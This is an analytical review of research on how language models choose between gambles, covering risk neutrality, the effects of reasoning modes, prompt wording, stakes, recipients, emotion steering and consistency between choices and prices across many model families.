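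With stated odds, the Think model's β for gains had already reached 1,000 after supervised fine-tuning, and the larger 32-billion-parameter Think model had the same estimates after all three stages. The Instruct model's β for gains rose from 309 to 320, then fell to 215. Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and tentatively suggest that the two kinds of model diverge during supervised fine-tuning.

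An effect of the later stages might not show in these figures, though, because a β that has reached its cap cannot rise further. On the questions with payoff histories, β for gains was still below its cap after supervised fine-tuning. It then rose with DPO from about 22 to 1,000 in the smaller Think model and from 418 to 1,000 in the larger one, so DPO may have some effect.

The order of training also complicates the claim about mathematics. The developers began the Instruct model's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model's first snapshot, so the Instruct model had already learned from the Think model's examples of reasoning. Its β for gains fell from 1,000 to 309 during that fine-tuning, so training in reasoning was evidently not enough to make the pattern last. Perhaps the later examples taught the model to answer without calculating first, but nobody has tested this.

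### Other models and other gambles

Some movement towards expected value came before today's reasoning models. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tried to estimate certainty equivalents for nine language models. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a check for consistent switching between a gamble and a sure amount. With gains, both were less risk-averse than people and neither distorted probabilities, though GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not substantially change its behaviour. General ability may therefore explain part of the pattern, and Ge and colleagues found that larger open models tended to resemble *economicus* more than smaller ones did.

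In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) report a result that is hard to reconcile with the two clusters. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with instruction-tuned models, a mathematics model and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They generated random pairs of lotteries, recorded each model's choices, and fitted a wide range of utility functions, including the linear function that represents risk neutrality. Then they checked how many new choices the best-fitting function predicted.

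The instruction-tuned models were the most predictable, at 94% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B. The corresponding base models reached 70% and 75%. Qwen2.5-Math reached 74% and the R1-style Llama model only 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If these last two models had reliably chosen the option with the larger expected value, a straight line should have predicted their choices well.

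However, the test may have been unfair to risk-neutral models, because both options had the same expected value in some of the lottery pairs. If half the pairs were like this and a risk-neutral model broke ties at random, no function could predict more than 75% of its choices. That could explain Qwen2.5-Math's result, but not one as low as 60%. Wang and colleagues may also have used a different version of Qwen2.5-Math from the instruction-tuned one Ge and colleagues tested. Even so, the R1-style model's result is a reason not to assume that a model trained to reason will maximise expected value on any given set of lotteries.

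Wang and colleagues also gave the models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, all six models scored in the "average" band, between 22.7 and 27.8 points. The instruction-tuned Llama model scored 14.7 when told to be cautious and 42.2 when told to be aggressive, while the R1-style version scored 21.5 and 31.4. Reasoning training may make a model harder to steer, but the difference could equally come from instruction tuning making a model easier to steer, because the base Llama model was about as hard to steer as the R1-style one.

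The models in all these comparisons also differ in their training data. The mathematics specialist was trained on more mathematics, which presumably includes more textbook lottery problems where the expected value is the correct answer. When the two groups answer differently, the cause could be their training data, the reasoning they write before answering, or both.

### What the training rewards

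Training a small model from scratch removes some of these uncertainties. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a model with about 10 million parameters, on a million calculations of the kind used to find expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The training data contained no ordinary language and no human choices.

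They then froze the model, fed it the sums for lotteries that people had faced, and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the model. A regression on these embeddings accounted for 71% of the variation in human choices across about 13,000 problems, compared with 32% for a regression on the difference in expected value. When the researchers reduced the embeddings to one dimension, they found curves like those economists fit to people's choices, with large amounts compressed and small probabilities inflated. These curves were most human-like when the amounts and probabilities in the training sums appeared about as often as they do in everyday life.

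A model trained only on this arithmetic can still represent numbers in a way that departs from risk neutrality. The evidence for this is limited, because Arithmetic-GPT made no choices itself, and the researchers used human data to fit the regression that turned its embeddings into predicted choices. The embeddings of an untrained copy already accounted for 21% of the variation. The experiment shows that skill at the arithmetic doesn't by itself determine how a model will use the result.

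The rewards used in training may determine whether a model is risk neutral. Many mathematics problems have one right answer, and some tests of economic reasoning use the same format. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 24,500 multiple-choice questions about rational decisions, each with exactly one correct answer. One of the skills it grades is "Maximize Expected Utility". Someone who maximizes expected utility can still be risk averse, but a question that gives only odds and amounts leaves out how much each amount is worth to the chooser. Such a question can have a single correct answer only if one option is better for everyone or if the grader assumes a utility function, and the simplest one to assume is linear. A developer who rewarded a model for its score on questions graded with a linear utility function would teach it risk neutrality, or at least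 teach it to treat gambles as exercises.

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B Instruct to predict human choices. The model reasoned in writing about a choice between two options, then predicted what percentage of people had picked each. The reward was 1 minus the error in the prediction. If 71% of people chose option B, a prediction of 71% earns a reward of 1, and a prediction of 100% earns 0.71. The expected-value rule alone would suggest 100% if B had the higher expected value.

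The model kept calculating expected values but did not treat them as the answer. Throughout training, expected value and risk aversion were the two most common ideas in its reasoning, each making up roughly 29% to 36% of the separate thoughts the researchers identified. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty also appeared. On problems the model had not seen, its predictions were about as accurate as those of a copy fine-tuned directly on the human percentages with no reasoning.

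For comparison, the researchers replaced the human percentages with the choices of an expected-value maximiser and trained the same starting model again. The model soon reasoned mainly by calculating and comparing expected values. It still mentioned risk aversion occasionally, possibly because the prompt still described the task as one about human choices.

Both runs started from the same model and used the same problems, so the difference in training data between reasoning and conversational models cannot explain the result. A model can calculate expected value in its written reasoning and still give a different answer if the reward favours that answer. Wang and colleagues found similar evidence when they fine-tuned models on choices generated by a utility function they had selected. They report that this changed the models' risk preferences more reliably than instructions or examples in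 the prompt did. The evidence from Zhu and colleagues is limited because their model was predicting other people's choices. A model could learn to forecast human caution very well and still choose the option with the larger expected value when making its own choice.

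## The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing one model with reasoning on and off avoids the training differences that complicate comparisons between models, because the weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. If a model takes a sure $9 over a 50% chance of $20 with reasoning off, but takes the gamble with reasoning on, its training data alone can't explain the change. The cause must be the written reasoning or something that comes with it.

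Reasoning brings other changes that could affect a model's choices. A model that reasons writes more text, which gives it more computation before it chooses, whatever the text is about. To check for this, a researcher could have the model first write a passage of the same length on an unrelated topic, such as the history of the bicycle. Prompting a model to reason also changes the question. "Think step by step" suggests that there is something to work out, which may be enough to make the model treat a gamble as a math exercise.

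Researchers can use the same prompt with a model's thinking mode on and off, but the developer controls what the setting does. The developer may have trained the two modes on different examples or limited how long the model can think.

A model that answers with a single letter may still work out that a 50% chance of $20 has an expected value of $10. The comparison therefore measures the effect of writing the calculation down, which should matter more when the arithmetic is harder, as with a 37% chance of $286.

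### Thinking mode and the sure-thing task

Tak and colleagues first tested whether models' choices were coherent. They used four axioms which together guarantee that some expected-utility formula fits a chooser's preferences:

- Completeness: the chooser can rank any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
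- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of them is better.

Models with thinking enabled satisfied the axioms more often than models without it, across several families and sizes.

A chooser with logarithmic utility satisfies the axioms without being risk-neutral. Noise alone can cause violations, so they don't show a different attitude to risk. For example, a chooser who tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons between A, B and C will produce a cycle one time in four. The results of this part of the study therefore fit a reduction in noise at least as well as a change in preferences.

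Tak and colleagues decided that models without thinking were too incoherent for a utility curve to mean much, so they based their main estimates on thinking models, specifically the small Qwen3-4B. Those estimates describe the model's choices with thinking on but do not measure how much thinking changed those choices.

In the sure-thing task, the model chooses between a sure amount S and a gamble that pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing. The researchers varied the three numbers and the wording of the prompt. For each difference in expected value, ΔEV = pG − S, they recorded how often the model gambled, and then they fitted the curve

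Pr(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ·ΔEV + c))

where τ measures how sharply the choices respond to the difference and c is a constant lean towards or away from gambling. The curve crosses 50% at ΔEV = −c/τ. If τ were 2 and c were −4, the model would usually gamble only when the gamble was worth over $2 more than the sure amount on average. Qwen3-4B's curve rose steeply at a difference of about zero, so it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value.

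The steepness is informative because the curve pools many different gambles. A chooser with square-root utility and no noise would value a 50% chance of $20 at $5, which is $5 below its expected value. It would value a 50% chance of $100 at $25, which is $25 below, and a 90% chance of $100 at $81, which is $9 below. Its choices would switch sharply for each gamble but at different values of ΔEV, so the pooled curve would rise gradually and well to the right of zero. A steep rise at zero means that the difference in expected value accounts for nearly every choice.

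Tak and colleagues then allowed for curved utility and distorted probabilities. They used a weighting formula named after Drazen Prelec,

w(p) = e^(−β(−ln p)^α)

which leaves probabilities as stated when α and β are both 1. The fitted weights were close to the stated probabilities, and the utility exponent ρ was about 1.

However, gambles with a single prize cannot fully establish both linear utility and undistorted probabilities. Suppose a chooser's utility is x^0.8 and it weights a probability p as p^0.8. It compares p^0.8 × G^0.8 with S^0.8, which always gives the same ranking as comparing pG with S, so it chooses exactly as a risk-neutral agent would. A gamble with two prizes would reveal the difference. Under the usual method of combining weights, this chooser values a coin flip between $50 and $100 at about $78, although the expected value is $75. The sure-thing task therefore shows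 only that Qwen3-4B chooses as a risk-neutral agent would when there is one prize.

In a separate task, Qwen3-4B could accept or reject coin flips that would win one amount or lose another. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains needs a possible win of at least $20 to accept a possible loss of $10. The model showed little of this loss aversion. Even with thinking, it was not neutral in every respect. It strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, and a prompt meant to induce fear made it almost stop gambling.

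Tak and colleagues also report that thinking models maximise expected gains by default when the prompt sets no goal. If the prompt had told the models to win as much as possible, choosing the higher expected value would only show that they were following instructions.

The default may be the model's own preference, or it may be a guess about how to interpret an incomplete question. If a model fills the gap by deciding that it should maximise profit, as in the $5 illustration, it has settled how to treat risk before it calculates anything.

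### Prompted reasoning in successive GPT models

Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models with and without prompted reasoning. The models came from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. The researchers gave each model the ladder with a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The basic wording of the prompt told the model to "internally assess which option is better" before answering, but with built-in reasoning off and no explanation allowed, the model had nowhere to write that assessment.

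Early models were closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned before answering. Across all the conditions, the average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The risk premium fell from 24% of the gamble's expected value to 7% and then 5%. A perfectly risk-neutral model would also have a 5% premium on this ladder if it took the sure amount at the tie.

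These averages combine direct and reasoned answers. If both count equally and GPT-4.1 had reached 9.5 when it reasoned, its direct answers would have averaged about 5.6, barely above the bottom of the ladder. GPT-4.1 more likely stayed somewhat cautious even after reasoning. Ross and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did not substantially change GPT-4's behaviour, which is consistent with this.

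The gap between direct and reasoned answers has probably closed in the full-size GPT-5.6, at least for this gamble. The average is 9.49, so both kinds of answer must be close to 9.5 unless one is too high by as much as the other is too low. Each full-size generation was also less sensitive overall to how the researchers asked for the choice, which includes the effect of reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the gap to early generations in their discussion, although they describe it as holding "across generations" in a chart caption.

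The evidence is weaker for the smaller versions. All GPT-5.6 models average within half a token of 9.49, but a model that averages 9.0 could still score 9.5 with reasoning and 8.5 without it. Earlier small models showed no consistent trend. The mini version rose from 7.23 at GPT-4 to 10.02 at GPT-4.1, while the nano version fell from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4. Mikaelson and colleagues call the 10.02 risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral model that splits its choices evenly at the tie also scores about 10.

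Ge and colleagues found that the reasoning model GPT-5.1 was close to *economicus* and the conversational model GPT-4.1 was far from it. With built-in reasoning off in both, GPT-5.1 is still much nearer to risk neutrality on the token ladder. Its direct answers averaged about 9.1, compared with 9.5 for its reasoned answers. So thinking tokens probably do not account for the whole difference between these two models. GPT-5.1's training or size must also affect how it answers without reasoning.

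Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that successive generations of models have become more able and more inclined to compute expected value, even when the format makes this harder. This would explain why newer models are both closer to risk neutrality and less affected by the format, since a correct calculation gives the same result in any format. They also mention greater scale and later stages of training as possible reasons for this stability.

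A harder gamble would help to test their suggestion. If GPT-5.6 relies on calculation, its answers with and without reasoning should differ again when the gamble is a 37% chance of 286 tokens. But a model with a risk-neutral preference would need the same arithmetic, so its answers could differ too.

The researchers also compared two ways of showing the ladder. In the separate version, the model saw one sure amount per prompt. In the joint version, it saw all eleven together. Early models were closer to risk neutrality in the joint version. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this, like the effect of reasoning, as a sign that models calculate when the format makes it easy.

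But in the joint version, a model can also look risk-neutral without calculating. The sure amounts run from 5 to 15, so the middle of the list is 10, which is also the gamble's expected value. A model that always switches halfway down the list will seem to have calculated that value. Mikaelson and colleagues say they usually present choices one at a time so that the range can't serve as a reference. A list from 2 to 12 would distinguish the two methods, because a model that switches halfway would do so at about 7, while one that calculates would still switch at about 10.

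Built-in thinking does not always remove the effect of layout. Mikaelson and colleagues ran four frontier models with their default reasoning settings. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 were the same in both layouts, but Claude Opus 5's differed by 1.46 tokens.

### Portfolios with the expected return stated

Reasoning has a less consistent effect when the question already states the expected value. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. They mainly studied direct answers, which they regard as a model's default preference before it reasons. As a check, they asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

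They scored each portfolio with the formula

V = μ − r(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (both in percent) and r is risk aversion. A risk-neutral chooser has an r of 0 and always takes the higher return. The chance of choosing portfolio B over portfolio A is then

Pr(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(V(B) − V(A)))

where k is decisiveness.

The table gives their estimates. The last two columns apply the formula to an example in which portfolio A returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. These columns leave out any bias towards the first or second position.

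| Model | k, direct | k, reasoned | r, direct | r, reasoned | Chance of B, direct | Chance of B, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 49% | 55% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 44% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 67% | 74% |

All four models became more decisive, though Gemma 2 only slightly. Risk aversion fell by over 40% in Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B.

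Qwen3-8B shows why risk aversion and choice consistency need separate estimates. It became more risk-averse when it reasoned, yet its chance of choosing the riskier portfolio, B, rose from 67% to 74%. This happened because it still valued B more highly than A and chose the higher-valued portfolio more consistently. Someone who saw only these choices might conclude that reasoning had made the model less risk-averse.

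None of the four came close to risk neutrality. If reasoning simply led models to choose the larger expected value, r should have fallen towards zero. The comparison would have been easy, because the prompt states both expected returns. Mikaelson and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its default settings and found a certainty equivalent of 9.50 when it chose tokens for itself. The same model can therefore look risk-neutral with a token gamble and cautious with a portfolio.

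One likely reason is that the portfolio prompt mentions risk explicitly and doesn't call for multiplying probabilities by payoffs. Finance textbooks also teach that investors should weigh return against risk, so a model that treats the question as a textbook exercise may include caution as part of the right answer. These models are small, and larger ones may respond differently to the same prompt.

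Reasoning also made the models more sensitive to the order of the options. When two portfolios were equally good, the fitted chance that Llama 3.1 would choose the first one listed rose from 54% to 93%. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 58% to 24%, so a mild bias towards the first option became a stronger bias towards the second. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may introduce new biases, or justify a choice already influenced by the order of the options.

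This is the opposite of the stability that Mikaelson and colleagues expect from calculation, but the two accounts are compatible. A calculation can settle the choice in the token gamble, while the choice between two portfolios that trade return against risk also depends on how much weight the model gives the extra risk, and the order of the options can influence that weight.

### One sentence or a mathematical explanation

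Ge and colleagues found that, for most models, asking for a one-sentence explanation with the answer brought choices closer to those of *economicus*. Asking for a mathematical explanation instead often undid part of this gain. If writing out a calculation is what moves models towards expected value, the mathematical request should have worked better.

This pattern was largely consistent among conversational models, both frontier and open. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, since both kinds of explanation moved its choices away from the benchmark. The reasoning models varied more:

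- GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were largely unaffected.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern of the conversational models.
- Qwen3-30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think made the same choices with a brief explanation as with none, but their choices changed significantly when the prompt asked for mathematics.

Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models lack mathematical training, so a request for mathematics may make them write more without making them reason better. The type of question may also have contributed, since most questions listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds. A model can write a one-sentence explanation from a rough impression of the list, but a request for a mathematical explanation may lead it to add up a hundred numbers and get the total wrong. If so, the same request might help when the odds are stated, because the model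 then needs only one multiplication per option.

That account fits models that are weak at arithmetic, but it fits the two large thinking models less well, and the request for mathematics affected them too. A limit on answer length might explain their results. Ge and colleagues capped each output at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and excluded any answer without a valid choice. A thinking model that starts a long calculation can reach the cap before it names an option. The remaining answers would then come disproportionately from runs in which the model calculated least, and with only ten runs per question, losing a few could change the result noticeably.

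The gain from a single sentence is also hard to attribute to reasoning. Even when the explanation comes after the letter, the request for it can affect the choice, because the request is in the prompt from the start. A model asked to justify its answer may favour the option with the higher expected value because that option is easier to defend. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the request the same but require the letter first in half the runs and last in the rest. If the gain came from the reasoning itself, it would disappear when the letter came first.

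## Whether the choices hold when the question changes

Asking for an explanation is one of many ways to change a prompt without changing the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues gave four frontier models 37 versions of their 20-token question, all with the same content. One version lists the options in a table, another gives the odds as "5 in 10 times", and others imitate a game show, a recipe or a detective novel. About thirty more versions add a sentence that shouldn't matter to someone with a settled attitude to risk, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

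The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent moved, in tokens. The first column is the standard deviation over repeats of the same prompt. The other columns give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents.

| Model | Repeats | Rewordings | Added sentences | Order of options | Separate or joint | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
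| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are spreads, so a larger number means a less stable model. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, which gets its own table backwards.)

The zeros are slightly weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because a ladder with one-token steps can miss small shifts. For the rewordings and added sentences, the researchers also excluded the most extreme fifth of the results, so about seven of the 37 rewordings could have had larger effects.

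Still, three of the four models were very stable. This stability fits a risk-neutral preference and the calculation rule equally well, because neither depends on tone or order. It is also weak evidence against the exercise reading. Some of the added sentences describe the question as a gambling simulation, a safety evaluation or a study of AI risk preferences, and a model trying to give the expected answer might have reacted to at least one of them. But the odds and amounts remain, so the question still looks like an exercise.

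Opus 5's choices are harder to explain. Its certainty equivalent moved by almost a token when the options changed places, which neither an attitude to risk nor a correct calculation would cause. Its choices apparently depend on something besides the two expected values, and small differences in the prompt can change them.

Presentation can also matter because it makes the best choice easier or harder to find. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models bid in auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is the best strategy whatever the other bidders do, so attitudes to risk can't explain bidding less. When the models had to name a single bid, Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 too little on average and GPT-4o $3.30 too little. When the price rose step by step and the models only had to say whether to stay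 in, the average shortfalls fell to $0.30 and $0.50. Trouble finding the best answer may also explain some of the earlier models' sensitivity to layout in gambles.

### Larger stakes

Mikaelson and colleagues also raised the gambles' expected value from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, so the smallest paid $5 or $15 and the largest paid $5 million or $15 million.

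The table gives approximate risk premiums for the six models, followed by three calculated benchmarks.

| Chooser | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Log utility, $50,000 of other wealth | almost 0% | 13.3% |
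| Log utility, no other wealth | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2, no other wealth | 25% | 25% |

Someone with log utility and no other wealth values each gamble at √(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.866 of its expected value, which gives the premium of 13.4%. Relative risk aversion measures the curvature of the utility function, and equals 0 for a risk-neutral chooser and 1 for log utility. When it equals 2, utility is −1/x, and the certainty equivalent is 1 / (½ ÷ 0.5 + ½ ÷ 1.5) = 0.75 of the expected value. No premium on these gambles can sensibly exceed 50%, because even the worse outcome pays half the expected value.

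So the caution at the top of the range is substantial. Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million in place of the coin flip between $5 million and $15 million, and GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about $9.2 million.

This is evidence against the four frontier models having a risk-neutral preference for money, and against their simply following a calculation rule. They turned down the larger amount even though the prompt stated the gamble's expected value and asked for an explanation before the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that stable answers on the token ladder are not enough to show that a model maximises expected value in general.

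The rising premiums resemble the behaviour of a risk-averse person who uses expected value as a shortcut for small sums but not large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern best because its premium starts at zero. The other three models are too cautious at $10 to fit it well. A log-utility chooser would demand a 5% premium at that stake only if they owned about $15. Their premium would reach 13% for a gamble worth $1,000 on average and then barely change, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues describe premiums that keep growing with the stakes.

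They are unsure of the cause. The frontier models may have learned this from human data, in which people become more cautious as real stakes rise, or later training may have taught them caution when a decision has large consequences. The exercise reading offers another possibility, because economics textbooks often use gambles over millions to teach that extra money matters less to the rich. Whatever the cause, a trial with small sums is a poor guide to how a model will choose with large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model on a small account, gives it the whole portfolio, and then finds that it has become too cautious.

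Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick appear to follow expected value most closely in this test, but they were much more risk-averse in another set of bare gambles, over dollars, which Mikaelson and colleagues used as a baseline for their realistic scenarios. When offered a 50% chance of $400 and otherwise nothing, Llama 4 had a risk premium of about 38%. Qwen3-8B took the sure amount at every rung of the ladder, even the lowest, although its certainty equivalent for a gamble of the same form on the token ladder was 9.50. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had premiums of 5%, which is consistent with risk neutrality.

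The gambles in the stakes test were less spread out, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If Llama 4 had switched at similar points on the ladder in that test, its premium would have been roughly 14% to 19%, but it never exceeded 4%. The most likely remaining explanation is that the stakes prompt gives the gamble's expected value. If so, Llama 4 and Qwen3-8B choose the larger expected value when the prompt includes that figure and do so much less reliably otherwise, which supports a calculation rule more than a preference.

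### Choosing for someone else

A rule that only calculates expected value ignores who receives the money. Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether the recipient affects models' choices by asking nine models to choose tokens for themselves, for another AI system or for a person. In the last two cases, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer.

They then tied the tokens to a consequence. For AI recipients, more tokens meant either more computing power or stronger steering of their future responses to be more helpful and aligned. For a person, each token was worth $10. The researchers did not try to convince the models that anyone would receive these things.

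The first three columns give certainty equivalents with no consequence attached. The last three show how much adding a consequence changed them. A minus sign means more caution, and "none" means the change did not pass the researchers' statistical test.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person | Computing power, itself | Steering, itself | Money, a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
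| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | none | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 | none | none | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.58 | 9.50 | none | unusable | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.50 | 9.46 | none | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 | none | none | −0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 | none | −0.32 | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 | none | none | none |
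| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 | −0.51 | −1.06 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 | −0.29 | −0.73 | +0.39 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers no matter who received the tokens or what the tokens bought. People often turn down small gambles that have a higher expected value than the alternative, so the simplest explanation is that the model calculated expected value and ignored the recipient.

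A more charitable explanation is that a model choosing by expected value has worked out what suits the person receiving the money. At $10 a token, the gamble is a 50% chance of $200, and a person with log utility and $50,000 would give up only about ten cents to avoid the risk. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for a person receiving money is about $79, which would suit someone with log utility who owned only about $150. But Opus 5's answer may well predict what people would choose better than expected value does.

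The bare calculation rule clearly fails for Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All three were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, by more than a token, although the numbers in the gamble were identical. This doesn't count against the models' own preferences being risk-neutral, because the prompt asked them to consider what the recipient would prefer.

The models' caution about their own computing power and steering fits that view less well, but doesn't refute it, because the prompts gave no exchange rate between tokens and either good. A model might reasonably assume that the first few extra processor cores help more than the last few, so a risk-neutral chooser could still prefer a sure amount of tokens. Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 were more cautious about steering themselves than about their own computing power. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that steering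 may matter more because it changes a model's behaviour directly.

The nine models gave 42 usable comparisons between tokens with a consequence and tokens without one. Twenty showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. Most of the shifts were smaller than one token. So consequences usually make models more cautious, but on this gamble the effect is small in all but a few models.

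### Predicting other people's choices

A model that merely has a risk-neutral preference has no reason to think that everyone else has one too. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models released in 2024 to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered.

When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected value. The correlation was 0.28 when it predicted without reasoning first, and 0.48 for people's actual choices. The other models' predictions also moved closer to expected value when they reasoned. When GPT-4o played a participant and made the choices itself, the correlation after reasoning was 0.90, similar to that for its predictions.

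The comparison with people exaggerates the gap somewhat. GPT-4o gave a firm answer to each problem, whereas the human figure is the share of people who chose an option. Even if a majority chose the option with the larger expected value in every problem, the size of that majority might vary from 55% to 95%, which would lower the correlation.

Reasoning made GPT-4o slightly better at predicting people's choices, raising the correlation between its predictions and those choices from 0.48 to 0.61. But its predictions moved much further towards expected value than towards human behaviour. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to the human choices than its predictions for people were.

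These results favour the calculation rule or the exercise reading over a changed preference, because the question was about somebody else's choices. But a model might assume that other people share its preference, as people sometimes do. It might also have learned that people assume others are rational. In a second task, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what someone liked from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges, and both the model and the judges reasoned as if the chooser were rational.

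Newer models may predict human caution better. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 clearly account for a person's preference for more safety, at least when they choose for that person. But nobody has repeated the prediction test on them, and that test covers many more kinds of gamble than a single coin flip.

### Emotions in the prompt

Tak and colleagues tried several emotion prompts on Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on. The fear prompt made the model almost stop gambling, however good the gamble was, and even mild fear had this effect. The anger prompt made it gamble more often, even when the sure amount exceeded the gamble's expected value.

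Psychologists find that fear also makes people more cautious, but usually not so cautious that they refuse every gamble. In the researchers' example, the model first states that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. The model can still calculate expected value, but it no longer uses the result to choose.

A bare calculation rule can't explain that, but the exercise reading can, because the prompt now asks the model to answer as a frightened person would. Refusing every gamble is a crude but understandable way to do it. Since the model is playing a role, the result is weak evidence about its own preferences.

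Tak and colleagues also induced emotions without mentioning them, by adding numbers to the model's internal activations in a pattern associated with an emotion. Fear induced this way made Qwen3-4B more cautious by degrees, though it still gambled more often when the gamble was better. Stronger interventions bent the fitted utility curve further from a straight line.

This result is harder to explain as instruction-following, since the prompt contained no instruction. It suggests that the model's near-neutrality depends on its internal state rather than being a fixed rule it applies to any pair of numbers. But the effects were smaller and less reliable than those of the prompts, and the intervention may simply have pushed the model towards text about frightened people, who tend to avoid risks.

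### Choosing and naming a price

A model's choices and prices should agree if it has a stable preference or applies the calculation rule correctly. A preregistered experiment with 25,920 model calls tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a likely small prize and an unlikely larger one. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles or named a selling price for one of them. If c is the share of choices that favour the likelier prize, and v is the chance that the model prices that gamble higher, the rate of inconsistency is

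I = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

where a tie in price counts as half. With the main wording, the rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. All four models became more consistent, Claude Opus 4.7 the most and GPT-5.5 the least.

Most of the disagreement between choices and prices ran in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. The models chose the likelier prize but put a higher price on the larger one. This pattern accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points at the lowest settings and 25.4 of the 30.7 at the highest. Random variation can't explain most of the disagreement. Even if the separately sampled choices and prices were matched up as favourably as possible, 27.1% would still disagree at the highest settings.

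This is weaker evidence against the calculation rule than it seems. The rule should leave almost no disagreement, but some of the pairs had nearly equal expected values. A perfect expected-value maximiser would give both gambles in such a pair the same price, so v would be ½ and the formula would give an inconsistency of 50% whatever the model chose. If the model also breaks ties in favour of the likelier prize, all of that disagreement is in the same direction as people's, and it remains under the favourable matching too.

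Rounding can also create ties. A model that prices gambles to the nearest dollar would price one worth $7.60 and one worth $8.40 both at $8. Ties would have to occur in about 61% of the pairs to explain the whole 30.7%, so they probably don't explain all of it. A fair test of the calculation rule would count only pairs with clearly different expected values.

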